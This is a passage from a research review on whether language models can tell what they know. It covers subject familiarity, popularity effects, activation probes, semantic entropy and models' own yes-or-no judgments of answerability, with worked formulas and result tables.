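Obeso and colleagues identify another limit, which is that many errors wrongly connect things that exist. Haiku's answer about Karpathy is one example. Both the researcher and the paper are real, so a check for invented names would not flag it. The team's probes may still catch some of these errors, because their training data included answers to trivia questions, where a wrong answer is often a real name. The probes also detected wrong solutions to math problems, with the linear version reaching an AUROC of 0.86 on the 70B model. To that extent, they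 predict whether an answer is correct as well as detecting unfamiliar names.

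## Whether recognizing the subject predicts a correct answer

A model usually recognizes a name because many of its training texts mention it, and those texts tend to contain facts about the person or thing named. Recognition should therefore predict correct answers, at least roughly.

### Popularity and accuracy

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues took questions from several quiz collections and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the researchers found evidence that the relationship was causal. They estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents.

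Mallen and colleagues, in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), used a measure that is easier to obtain, a subject's popularity, as a stand-in for how often the web discusses it. They built a set of questions called PopQA from Wikidata facts, and used popularity to decide for each question whether to give the model retrieved text.

Even when a subject is popular, few training documents may contain the answer to a particular question about it. Suppose 10,000 training documents mention a footballer, 6,000 of them also name his club, and five name his birthplace. His popularity is the same whether the question is about his club or his birthplace, and so is a signal that the model recognizes his name.

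A subject's popularity still matters for the accuracy of recent models. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, asked three language models to write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, sorted by Wikipedia page views. A program split each response into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The table gives the share of claims that Wikipedia supported.

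| | Llama 3 8B, popular | Llama 3 8B, rare | GPT-5, popular | GPT-5, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Disasters | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Car models | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

GPT-5 made an average of 30 claims about a popular river and nearly as many (27) about a rare one, so the number of unsupported claims rose from about 8 to about 14.

Some of this gap may come from the checking, because rare subjects have less detailed Wikipedia articles, so a true claim about them is more likely to lack support. When the researchers let the checker use other Wikipedia pages as well, GPT-5's gap shrank by nearly half in all three categories, mostly because its scores for popular subjects fell. They suspect the extra pages interfered with the checking. A simpler test is evidence that the effect is real. GPT-5's typical error about the length of a river was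 51 km for popular rivers and 99 km for rare ones, even though rare rivers are generally shorter.

*Beyond Questions* (2026) measures separately how much a model can tell about a subject and how reliable its statements are. GPT-5.4's recall (the share of the reference facts it supplied) rose from 0.24 for the least popular subjects to 0.39 for the most popular, but its precision (the share of its statements that were right) rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures, with precision rising from 0.51 to 0.63. For some models, a subject's popularity affects how many facts they supply more than how reliable those facts are.

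Obscure facts can also be harder for a model to recall even when it has encoded them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Letting it reason first narrowed that gap from 21 points to 12.5.

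But Wikipedia is an unusually favorable source, and reasoning seems to help little when a model never learned the fact. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tests five open models on 791,060 obscure facts in Arabic and English. In each language, each model failed to show knowledge of 67 to 93% of the facts. When the models reasoned about facts they didn't know, at least 98.8% of the reasoning text led to a wrong answer. The models also tended to lack the same facts. For any two models, 75 to 91% of the facts unknown to at least one were unknown to both.

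### Familiarity and the stability of judgments

A correct answer is more useful if the model still gives it when the surrounding text changes. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 21 open models on true statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India." They recorded which statements each model judged true, then asked again with 100 other statements before the question.

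Some of the added statements came from well-known fiction, for example that Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean. Others used invented names, such as a city called Norminsk in a country called Jamoates. The researchers measured how many judgments the model withdrew:

Retraction rate = true statements accepted at first but not afterward ÷ true statements accepted at first

These are the median rates across models for two of the three subjects.

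| Added statements | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names, spelled like real ones | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented names, spelled like fictional ones | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fiction | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fiction, only what is true in the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Unfamiliar additions thus disturbed the models more than familiar ones. For medical statements, the third subject, the difference was less marked.

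The experiment varied the familiarity of the added statements, not of the statement being judged, so it does not show that models hold familiar beliefs more firmly. In 15 of the 21 models, the withdrawn statements often involved rare or obscure concepts, which hints at such an effect. But this analysis was exploratory, and the researchers used another language model to suggest the themes.

The answer options may also have contributed. A model could reply that a statement was true, false, or neither, and either of the last two counted as withdrawing it. A hundred sentences about places that do not exist might make "neither" look like the expected reply. Since Dies and colleagues counted withdrawals only among true statements, their results don't show whether models hold false beliefs less firmly.

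### Famous, obscure and invented names

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured recognition and correctness on the same names. Bielik is a family of language models built mainly for Polish. Brzezinka tested versions with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter version is a compressed copy of a larger model, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

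The names came from four domains: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each domain had 42 famous names, such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski, 42 real but obscure names, and 42 invented ones that looked plausibly Polish. The model received one question in Polish for each name, "Who is …? Answer in one sentence", or "What is …?" for cities.

Brzezinka's starting idea was that retrieving a memory might concentrate activity in a few neurons, the individual units within a layer, while making something up might spread it over many. He read the activations at the last token of the question, before the model had produced any of its answer. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, its share of the activity is:

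pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²

Two measures of dispersion follow from these shares:

Inverse participation ratio (IPR) = Σ pᵢ²

Spectral entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Suppose a layer had only four neurons. If all four were equally active, each share would be 0.25, the IPR would be 0.25 and the entropy would be 1.39. If their activations were 3, 1, 1 and 1, the shares would be 0.75, 0.083, 0.083 and 0.083, the IPR would be 0.58 and the entropy would be 0.84. Dividing 1 by the IPR gives the effective number of active neurons, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second. Brzezinka capped the highest 1% of activations before calculating the shares because a few neurons are extremely active on almost any input.

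Dispersion separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00 in every domain and at every model size. A probe trained on labeled examples reached 0.99 to 1.00. These figures come from whichever layer worked best, which inflates any method's score. To measure this effect, Brzezinka shuffled the athletes' labels thousands of times, picking the best layer each time. Only one shuffle in twenty exceeded an AUROC of about 0.71. When he chose the layer using half of the athletes and tested it on the other half, dispersion still averaged 0.93 to 0.97.

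Famous and obscure athletes separated equally well, at 0.97 to 1.00. Both groups have real names, so the separation doesn't depend only on invented names being odd strings of letters. Obscure and invented athletes were harder to tell apart, at 0.70 to 0.82. That is above chance, so either the spelling of the invented names had some effect or the models were slightly familiar with some of the obscure athletes. A high dispersion score therefore suggests that the model doesn't know the name, but not that the name is invented.

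### How often the famous athletes got correct answers

For athletes only, Brzezinka also sampled five answers per name and had Claude Opus 4.8 grade the answers about famous athletes under two rules. The strict rule required answers to be factually correct. An athlete counted as fully correct only if all five answers passed. Some failures were unfair because answers were cut off at 64 tokens and unreadable verdicts counted as wrong. The soft rule required the right person and sport and penalized major invented achievements, but it allowed omissions and answers that were cut short.

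| Model size | AUROC, famous v. invented athletes | Strict, all 5 correct | Soft, all 5 correct | Soft, at least 3 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.95 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 | 19 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 | 36 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 | 34 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 | 41 of 42 |

The familiarity signal was already near its maximum in the smallest model, but under the strict rule that model did not give five correct answers about any famous athlete. When small models failed, they mostly identified the athlete correctly but added false details, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won.

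How often a model recognizes a subject but fails to answer correctly depends heavily on the grading. Requiring five correct answers out of five lowers the number of successes, much as requiring four out of four did for Calderon and colleagues. Under the most lenient rule, the largest model succeeded with 41 of the 42 athletes it recognized, while the smallest still succeeded with fewer than half. An overseer who only needs to know what sport someone plays could therefore rely on the largest model's recognition much more than one who needs a list of medals.

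The AUROC may also be flat because the test is easy. Even a small model can tell a national hero from an invented person, so it can score near the maximum and leave little room for a larger model to do better. Brzezinka acknowledges that larger models might still be better at recognizing moderately well-known people.

A sharper test is whether dispersion separates right from wrong answers among the famous athletes alone. Brzezinka tried this for each model with three soft cutoffs, and eight of the twelve combinations had at least eight athletes on each side. Dispersion scored 0.68 to 0.78 in those eight. Shuffled labels could produce some of these scores, because each is again the best of many layers, now with only 42 athletes.

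A probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones had scores ranging from 0.58 to 0.93. The top score came from the largest model, which answered correctly for 33 athletes and incorrectly for only nine, and Brzezinka treats it as suggestive. For the same model and grades, dispersion scored 0.68, about the same as the model's uncertainty over the first token of its answer (0.70). The experiment was too small to rule out a real correctness signal, and testing for one would require probes trained on many more graded answers.

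### Semantic entropy as a comparison

Brzezinka compared dispersion with semantic entropy, the measure of disagreement among repeated answers that Obeso and colleagues also used. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) sets out three steps: sample several answers, group the ones that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "He was born in Kraków" and "Kraków is his birthplace" do. The simplest version, used in *HalluScan* (2026), needs only the size of each group:

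pₖ = answers in group k ÷ all answers

Semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

If three of five answers give Kraków, one gives Łódź and one gives Gdańsk, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.95. It would be 0 if all five agreed and 1.61 if all five differed. A model that gives the same wrong city every time therefore has an entropy of 0, the most consistent score possible.

Brzezinka used five answers per athlete, fewer than the typical ten or more, so his results may understate how well the method works. The ranges below cover the different model sizes.

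| Comparison, athletes only | Dispersion | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Famous v. invented | 0.95–0.98 | 0.71–0.83 |
| Famous v. obscure | 0.97–1.00 | 0.83–0.93 |
| Right v. wrong, 42 famous athletes | 0.68–0.78 | not reported |
| Right v. wrong, all 126 athletes | not reported | 0.78–0.87 |

Familiarity performs best in both comparisons between names the model knows and names it does not. It is not reliably better than chance or first-token uncertainty at separating right from wrong answers about famous athletes.

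Brzezinka also concludes that semantic entropy wins on correctness, but the figures do not establish that. Its scores of 0.78 to 0.87 include the 84 obscure and invented athletes, about whom nearly every answer was presumably wrong. Take the largest model, with 19 athletes fully correct under the strict rule and 107 not. Suppose none of the 84 was answered correctly, and imagine a signal that recognized famous names perfectly but could only guess which answers about them were right. Each correct athlete would outrank all 84 unfamiliar ones and, on average, half of the 23 famous ones with wrong answers:

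AUROC = (84 + 11.5) / 107 = 0.89

Semantic entropy scored 0.87 for that model. A signal that measures only familiarity could thus match it on the full set while being useless for detecting errors about the famous athletes. Finding out which method better detects errors about familiar subjects would require comparing both on the 42 famous athletes.

### Two refusals in 2,520 answers

Bielik hardly ever refused or hedged when a name was unfamiliar. Another Claude model checked all 2,520 answers about athletes (five from each of four models for each of 126 names) and found one hedged answer and two refusals, both from the largest model. The other models still wrote biographies of invented athletes, although a simple calculation on their activations could show that the names were unfamiliar.

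The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it does not prevent them. Brzezinka gave the same questions to two versions of Google's Gemma 4. The 12-billion-parameter version declined all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. The smaller version did not decline all five times for any athlete. Bielik's lack of refusals therefore probably reflects how its developers trained it to respond, as with the small Qwen model that Kazei studied.

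In Gemma, the familiarity signal was weaker for athletes and musicians, whose famous names are often known mainly in Poland, than for cities and writers. This would be expected if the signal depends on the names in a particular model's training data rather than on a researcher's list of famous people.

The study also measured correctness only for athletes and only in Polish. Claude models did all the grading, so a shared gap in their knowledge of Polish sport could have affected several results. The cap on extreme activations was the most favorable of four settings Brzezinka tried on the smallest model, though dispersion still worked with the other three.

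### False answers built on true associations

Many texts mention Barack Obama and Chicago together because he lived and worked there for years. A model can use that association to say correctly that he taught law in Chicago, or to say wrongly that he was born there (he was born in Honolulu). *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* shows that errors based on such associations look much like correct answers inside a model. The paper's own example of a correct answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, is such an error, since he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

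The researchers gave 12,293 incomplete sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", to two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention from later tokens to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, which meant that the answer depended strongly on the subject. They called the rest unassociated, as when a model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston says that she was born in Portland.

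Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The proportions changed sharply with the popularity of the subject.

| Llama 3 8B | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated error | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated error | 94% | 34% |

Popularity therefore predicted accuracy well overall. But associated errors made up about 1% of the errors on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular ones, so the more popular subjects had a larger share of errors that one cannot detect from familiarity.

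The researchers then tested how well five signals could separate each kind of error from correct answers. Three were probes trained on labeled examples, and the other two were single numbers.

| Signal | Associated errors, Llama / Mistral | Unassociated errors, Llama / Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 / 0.57 | 0.91 / 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.92 / 0.87 |
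| Activations at the last token | 0.69 / 0.63 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 / 0.46 | 0.86 / 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.87 / 0.84 |

Popularity and answer probability were no better than guessing for detecting associated errors. Methods that compare several answers also performed poorly, so semantic entropy may not be enough to detect them. The probes could still detect these errors to some extent, and their score of 0.69 suggests that activations contain a little information about correctness beyond whether the model is drawing on what it has learned about the subject.

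The contrast results partly from how the errors were labeled. Associated errors were selected for depending on the subject as strongly as correct answers do, so they were bound to resemble correct answers internally to some extent, particularly in attention. The researchers therefore also disturbed the activations at the subject's name and at the last token, and these changes affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways. The labels are also limited because blocking attention can show that an answer depends on the name, but not that it rests on a true association like the one between Obama and Chicago.

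A familiarity signal cannot flag associated errors, Haiku's mistake about Karpathy's paper among them, because the model really is familiar with the subject.

### Errors despite knowing the answer

A model can also get a question wrong even when it has learned the particular fact. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) classify errors by whether the model has learned the fact and how certain it is of its wrong answer.

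| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Has the fact | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Lacks the fact | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

They tested three open models on two large sets of trivia questions, asking each question six times. They counted a model as having a fact if all six answers were right and as lacking it if all six were wrong. Few questions fell in between. On TriviaQA, one of the two sets, Llama 3.1 8B got 66% of the questions right every time and 31% wrong every time.

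Simhi and colleagues then repeated the questions that a model had always answered correctly, but with different text in front. Some of the added text was an instruction to be truthful, some imitated a hesitant user, and some was an ordinary request for help. The models got 3 to 14% of these questions wrong. Llama had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. Familiarity with Greenland cannot explain the change, because the question was the same both times.

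Six correct answers under one form of prompt may be too generous a definition of having a fact, so the researchers tested the definition by steering. They shifted the model's activations away from the average for wrong answers and toward the average for right ones, which cannot supply a fact the model never learned. Steering corrected 13 to 21% of the errors on facts the models were classified as having, compared with 5 to 7% on facts they were classified as lacking. The difference supports the classification, although most errors of both kinds remained.

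When the models gave wrong answers about facts they knew, they were highly certain in 9 to 43% of cases, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the first token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy. They set the cutoff for high certainty where it best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each to avoid exaggerating the problem.

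On the harder set of questions, Mistral 7B made errors on about 9% of the known facts under ordinary prompts, and about 40% of those errors had a high first-token probability. So of 1,000 questions it had answered correctly six times out of six, it would get roughly 90 wrong with a different introduction, about 36 of them confidently. An overseer checking for low certainty would miss those 36. Checking for unfamiliar subjects would probably not help either, because a model that has learned a fact about a subject has normally seen the subject in training.

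In some confident errors, the right answer still ranks high among the model's possible next tokens. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines wrong answers to which models gave a probability of at least 95%. For Mistral 7B, the right answer's median rank was 6 on questions about common subjects and 42 on questions about obscure ones. When a model errs about a familiar subject, it is thus more likely to have had the right answer available and failed to select it, while errors about obscure subjects more often reflect facts the model barely learned.

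## Whether a model can predict its own success

A researcher can train a probe to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, rather than use familiarity as a proxy. The probe's training labels then record whether the model answered correctly, whereas those in *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) record whether a name occurred in the model's training data. Even a probe trained on correctness can score well just by detecting fame, because models are more often correct about famous subjects.

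In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the idea of asking a model for the probability that it knows an answer. According to *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024), they trained an extra output, called a value head, to predict whether the model knew the answer to an open-ended question, and got promising results. They used proprietary models and released no code, so later researchers had to build their own versions.

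### A probe read before the answer

One such version, by Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, works on open models. The researchers gave a model a trivia question and recorded its activations at the last token of the question, before it had produced any of its answer. They then let the model answer and marked the answer right or wrong. After thousands of questions, they averaged the activations for the questions the model got right and, separately, for those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages is the correctness direction:

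w = μ_right − μ_wrong

A new question with activations h gets a score for how far it lies along that direction, measured from the midpoint m of the two averages:

Score = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged 4 and 1 for right answers and 0 and 1 for wrong ones. The direction is then (4, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A question with activations of 3 and 5 scores +1, which puts it on the side of the right answers. The second activation doesn't affect the score because its average was the same in both groups.

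For each of six models, the researchers chose the best layer, which was usually between the middle and the end of the network. They tested the trivia direction on other subjects without refitting it. For comparison, they trained a classifier on numerical summaries that a separate OpenAI model produced from each question's text, and they asked each of the six models to state its confidence as a percentage. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six models.

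| Test questions | Probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Grade-school word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The question text predicted success slightly better than the probe on trivia but worse on the other factual subjects. The probe therefore uses something about the model that carries over to new subjects. However, for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, stated confidence predicted success at arithmetic better (0.91) than the probe did (0.84).

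Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and mathematical correctness have different directions, but that does not explain why the trivia direction worked for simple sums such as 5 plus 2. Another possible explanation is that word problems take several steps, so whether a model will succeed may not be settled when it finishes processing the question. The models also solved only 11 to 44% of the word problems, so the prompts may have led them to answer without working through the steps. Probes trained on the word problems did reasonably well, so the activations contain some information about success on them, though perhaps only about how hard each problem is.

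### Whether the probe has learned more than fame

The most extreme scores for one model, Mistral 7B, look much like a ranking by fame. Among the birth years it got right, the scores were highest for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein and among the lowest for the British actor Jim Carter. A. A. Milne, the creator of Winnie-the-Pooh, scored high even though the model got his birth year wrong by a decade. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret the direction as a measure of confidence, but fame would explain these cases equally well.

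One baseline is how well someone could predict a model's success without looking inside it. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, gave questions to a separate model with 22.7 million parameters, too small to store many facts, and trained a classifier on its activations to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six sets of questions.

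The classifier could succeed because some topics are easier than others, and because a question with two possible answers is easy to guess. Mistakes in the answer key help too. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, it marks "mathematics" as wrong, and a classifier can learn that questions of this kind tend to fail. Seo and colleagues therefore estimate the contribution of the model's own state by subtraction:

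Model-specific part ≈ AUROC of a probe on the model − AUROC from the question alone

| Questions | Probe | Question alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (short facts) | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, tested on new topics | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| HotpotQA without two-option questions | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
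| Explain, tested on new topics | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.07 |

A probe that scored 0.89 thus got most of its advantage over guessing from the questions. The subtraction is rough, because a probe may use the same information as the question-only classifier and AUROCs are not additive. It also doesn't remove the effect of fame. The small model has no information about which footballers appeared often in Llama's training data, so Llama's familiarity with a name counts as part of its "model-specific" knowledge.

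The next check is to predict success from popularity alone. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, was nearly as good as the best probe at detecting unassociated errors. But page views are an imperfect measure of exposure. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), their correlation with the probability that models gave to names averaged 0.70 across 22 models. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models' judgments of popularity follow how often a name occurs in their training data more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. A probe that beats page views may therefore just be a better measure of exposure.

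A more decisive control would compare different questions about the same subjects. Suppose a model's answers about two people are as follows.

| | Birthplace | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | right | wrong |
| Person B | wrong | right |

Neither fame nor question difficulty can explain this pattern, because each person is equally famous in both columns and each column contains one right and one wrong answer. Adding the two together cannot explain it either. If a and b are the people's fame scores and x and y are the ease of the two questions, the right answers have a combined score of (a + x) + (b + y), the same as the wrong ones, (a + y) + (b + x). A probe that scored the right answers higher over many such sets would have to use something about the particular facts. The city and birth-year questions cannot provide this test, because each set asks only one kind of question.

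Researchers could also control exposure by inventing the subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented people's diaries, each one to eight entries long, and asked for all of a given person's entries. Models with enough parameters and training data learned to produce the right number of entries, while smaller ones seemed to stop at random. In a similar experiment, the training texts could mention every invented person equally often but vary in which facts they supply.

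Studies of reasoning tasks need a separate control for problem difficulty. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses separate probes for a model's expected success and for how difficult people find a problem. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models had to write conclusions from sets of premises. Four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, predicted success on new material better than any probe read before the model answered.

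### The model's own yes or no

An overseer without access to activations can ask the model whether it can answer. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, use the question "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compute a score from the probabilities of the two replies:

J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.45 and "no" 0.15, J is 0.75. Fu and colleagues count any score above 0.5 as a judgment that the model can answer, and compare it with whether the answer is in fact correct. They call it an illusion when the model judges that it can answer but gets the answer wrong, and an omission when it judges that it cannot answer but gets the answer right:

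Illusion rate = wrong answers judged answerable ÷ all wrong answers

Omission rate = right answers judged unanswerable ÷ all right answers

Qwen2.5-7B answered 672 of 1,000 trivia questions correctly. It had judged about 224 of the 328 questions it got wrong to be answerable (an illusion rate of 68%) and about 82 of the 672 it got right to be unanswerable (an omission rate of 12%). J had an AUROC of 0.69.

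Fu and colleagues use "feeling of knowing" only for this behavior and do not suggest that the model experiences anything. They used causal tracing to find where the judgment arises. They corrupted the activations at the subject of a question, restored the original activations one layer at a time, and measured how far the original judgment returned. Restoring activations had the largest effect about two-thirds of the way through the network in Qwen2.5 models of all sizes. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this peak stayed at layer 20 or 21 of 28 when the researchers reworded the request or replaced "yes" and "no" with numbers or letters.

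Kevin Meng and colleagues used the same method in 2022 to trace the recall of facts, and found it about a third of the way through the model. Fu and colleagues conclude that the judgment is an evaluation of what the model knows, not an act of recall. The later peak fits that view, but it could also be where the model turns an earlier evaluation into a reply. The late signal appeared at the tokens just before the reply, whether or not the judgment was correct. The two measurements also come from different models.

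### New facts and an outdated judgment

Developers often train a finished model further to update its knowledge. Fu and colleagues did this with seven models, using ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers, and then tested whether the models' judgments about what they could answer reflected their updated knowledge. Afterward, they trained the same models to make these judgments.

| Model | Accuracy before → after new facts | AUROC of J before → after new facts | AUROC after judgment training |
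|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.52 → 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.53 → 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.74 → 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.72 → 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.82 → 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.74 |

Accuracy rose in all seven models, but the AUROC of the judgment fell in six. The declines were uneven. The two smallest models were already close to guessing, three others lost only 0.03 to 0.04, and the 3-billion-parameter model lost nearly all its ability to tell which questions it could answer.

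The damage also varied between training runs. The AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.69 to 0.52 in the main experiment, which used a different training setup, and averaged 0.63 across three further runs. In the main experiment, the model's accuracy on questions outside the training set also fell from 67% to 55%, so some of the mismatch may come from damage to its older knowledge.

The errors shifted in different directions. In the table's experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model's omission rate rose from 20% to 39% and its illusion rate fell. The 32-billion-parameter model's illusion rate rose from 62% to 73%. An overseer therefore could not correct both models with the same change to the cutoff.

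Fu and colleagues found that training on facts changed the early and middle layers most, while training on judgments mainly changed the late ones. After training on facts, the late layers may therefore keep interpreting activations as they did before. A mismatch can also arise without changing the weights. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) asked models which words they had produced and which a user had supplied. They found that feedback could raise accuracy while making confidence a worse predictor of it.

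### Training the judgment along with the facts

As a remedy, Fu and colleagues propose adding two sets of weights, one for knowledge and one for judgment, and training them in three stages.

They first collect 32 of the model's answers to each question and correct only the parts that are wrong. If the model writes that Charlotte Brontë wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, they replace her name with Jane Austen's and train the model only on the replacement. Leaving the rest of the response unchanged is meant to disturb the model's judgment less. They also save copies of the model during training.

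In the next stage, they freeze those copies and train the judgment weights to predict what each copy can answer. The right judgment about Austen may be "no" for an early copy and "yes" for a later one, so the judgment has to depend on the current state of the knowledge weights rather than on a memorized list of easy questions.

Finally, reinforcement learning trains the model to reason briefly, judge whether it can answer, and then either answer or explain why it cannot. The model earns 2 points for a correct answer after a justified "yes" and loses 2 points for a wrong answer to a question beyond its ability. It earns only half a point for a good explanation for declining such a question and loses 1 point for declining a question it could have answered, so it does not gain by refusing everything.

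These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 trivia questions that it had not trained on.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC of J | Illusion rate | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 0.69 | 68% | 12% |
| Corrected answers | 67.9% | 0.60 | 60% | 28% |
| Judgment added | 69.9% | 0.77 | 48% | 19% |
| Reinforcement learning added | 69.2% | 0.81 | 43% | 18% |

The gentler way of teaching facts still harmed the model's judgment of what it could answer, but training that judgment more than repaired the harm. The finished model still judged that it could answer 43% of the questions it got wrong. A rival method applied to the original model, without any new facts, also reached an AUROC of 0.81, although it lowered accuracy to 62%. The remedy's main benefit is that the judgment stays reliable when the model's knowledge changes. Over three updates, a judgment retrained each time kept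 an AUROC of about 0.80, while one trained only after the first update fell to 0.75 and its illusion rate rose from 46% to 75%.

The improvement carried over to three other sets of questions but was smaller, with the AUROC rising from 0.77 to 0.81, from 0.67 to 0.73 and from 0.60 to 0.64. Judgment training failed on two older Llama 2 models, whose AUROC stayed at 0.50. The researchers tested the full method only on short factual answers.

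### What moves the judgment

A judgment trained on correctness can still respond to misleading cues, such as agreement among wrong answers. Fu and colleagues collected 1,149 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly 16 times out of 16. The trained judgment's average score was 0.41 when the wrong answers were scattered and 0.81 when at least 80% of them agreed. Only 31 questions had that much agreement, and the overall correlation between agreement and score was modest (0.24), but accuracy cannot explain the trend because every answer was wrong.

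They then put short texts in front of 1,460 questions, leaving out any text that contained the right answer.

| Text added | Average J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 41% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 48% |
| Correct related sentences | 0.68 | 51% |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.77 | 40% |

Unrelated words greatly lowered the model's confidence without lowering its accuracy, and false sentences on the right subject produced the highest confidence. Koriat's students similarly felt surer when more fragments came to mind, including wrong ones. The tests do not show whether the original model was equally sensitive to such cues or became so in training.

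Reasoning can give a model better evidence about whether it will succeed. Fu and colleagues had the model solve 440 competition-style mathematics problems, then showed it increasing portions of its own solution and asked whether it could solve the problem correctly. The AUROC for correctness rose as follows.

| Portion of the solution shown | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
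| 75% | 0.74 |
| All | 0.91 |

The starting value is similar to the weak results of the question-only probe on word problems. More than half of the improvement came in the last quarter of the solution, which would usually include the final answer. By then the model is closer to checking finished work than to predicting success. The judgment is still fairly weak halfway through, so it is much less useful to an overseer who wants to save the compute a long solution requires.

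### Whether models act on their confidence

Some evidence suggests that models use their confidence to decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured how confident models were on 1,000 four-option questions, then repeated the questions and let the models decline to answer. GPT-4o declined 57% of them. Its earlier confidence predicted which ones it would decline much better than the difficulty of the question or features of the text did. It correctly answered 69% of the questions it didn't decline, compared with 64% when it had to answer them all.

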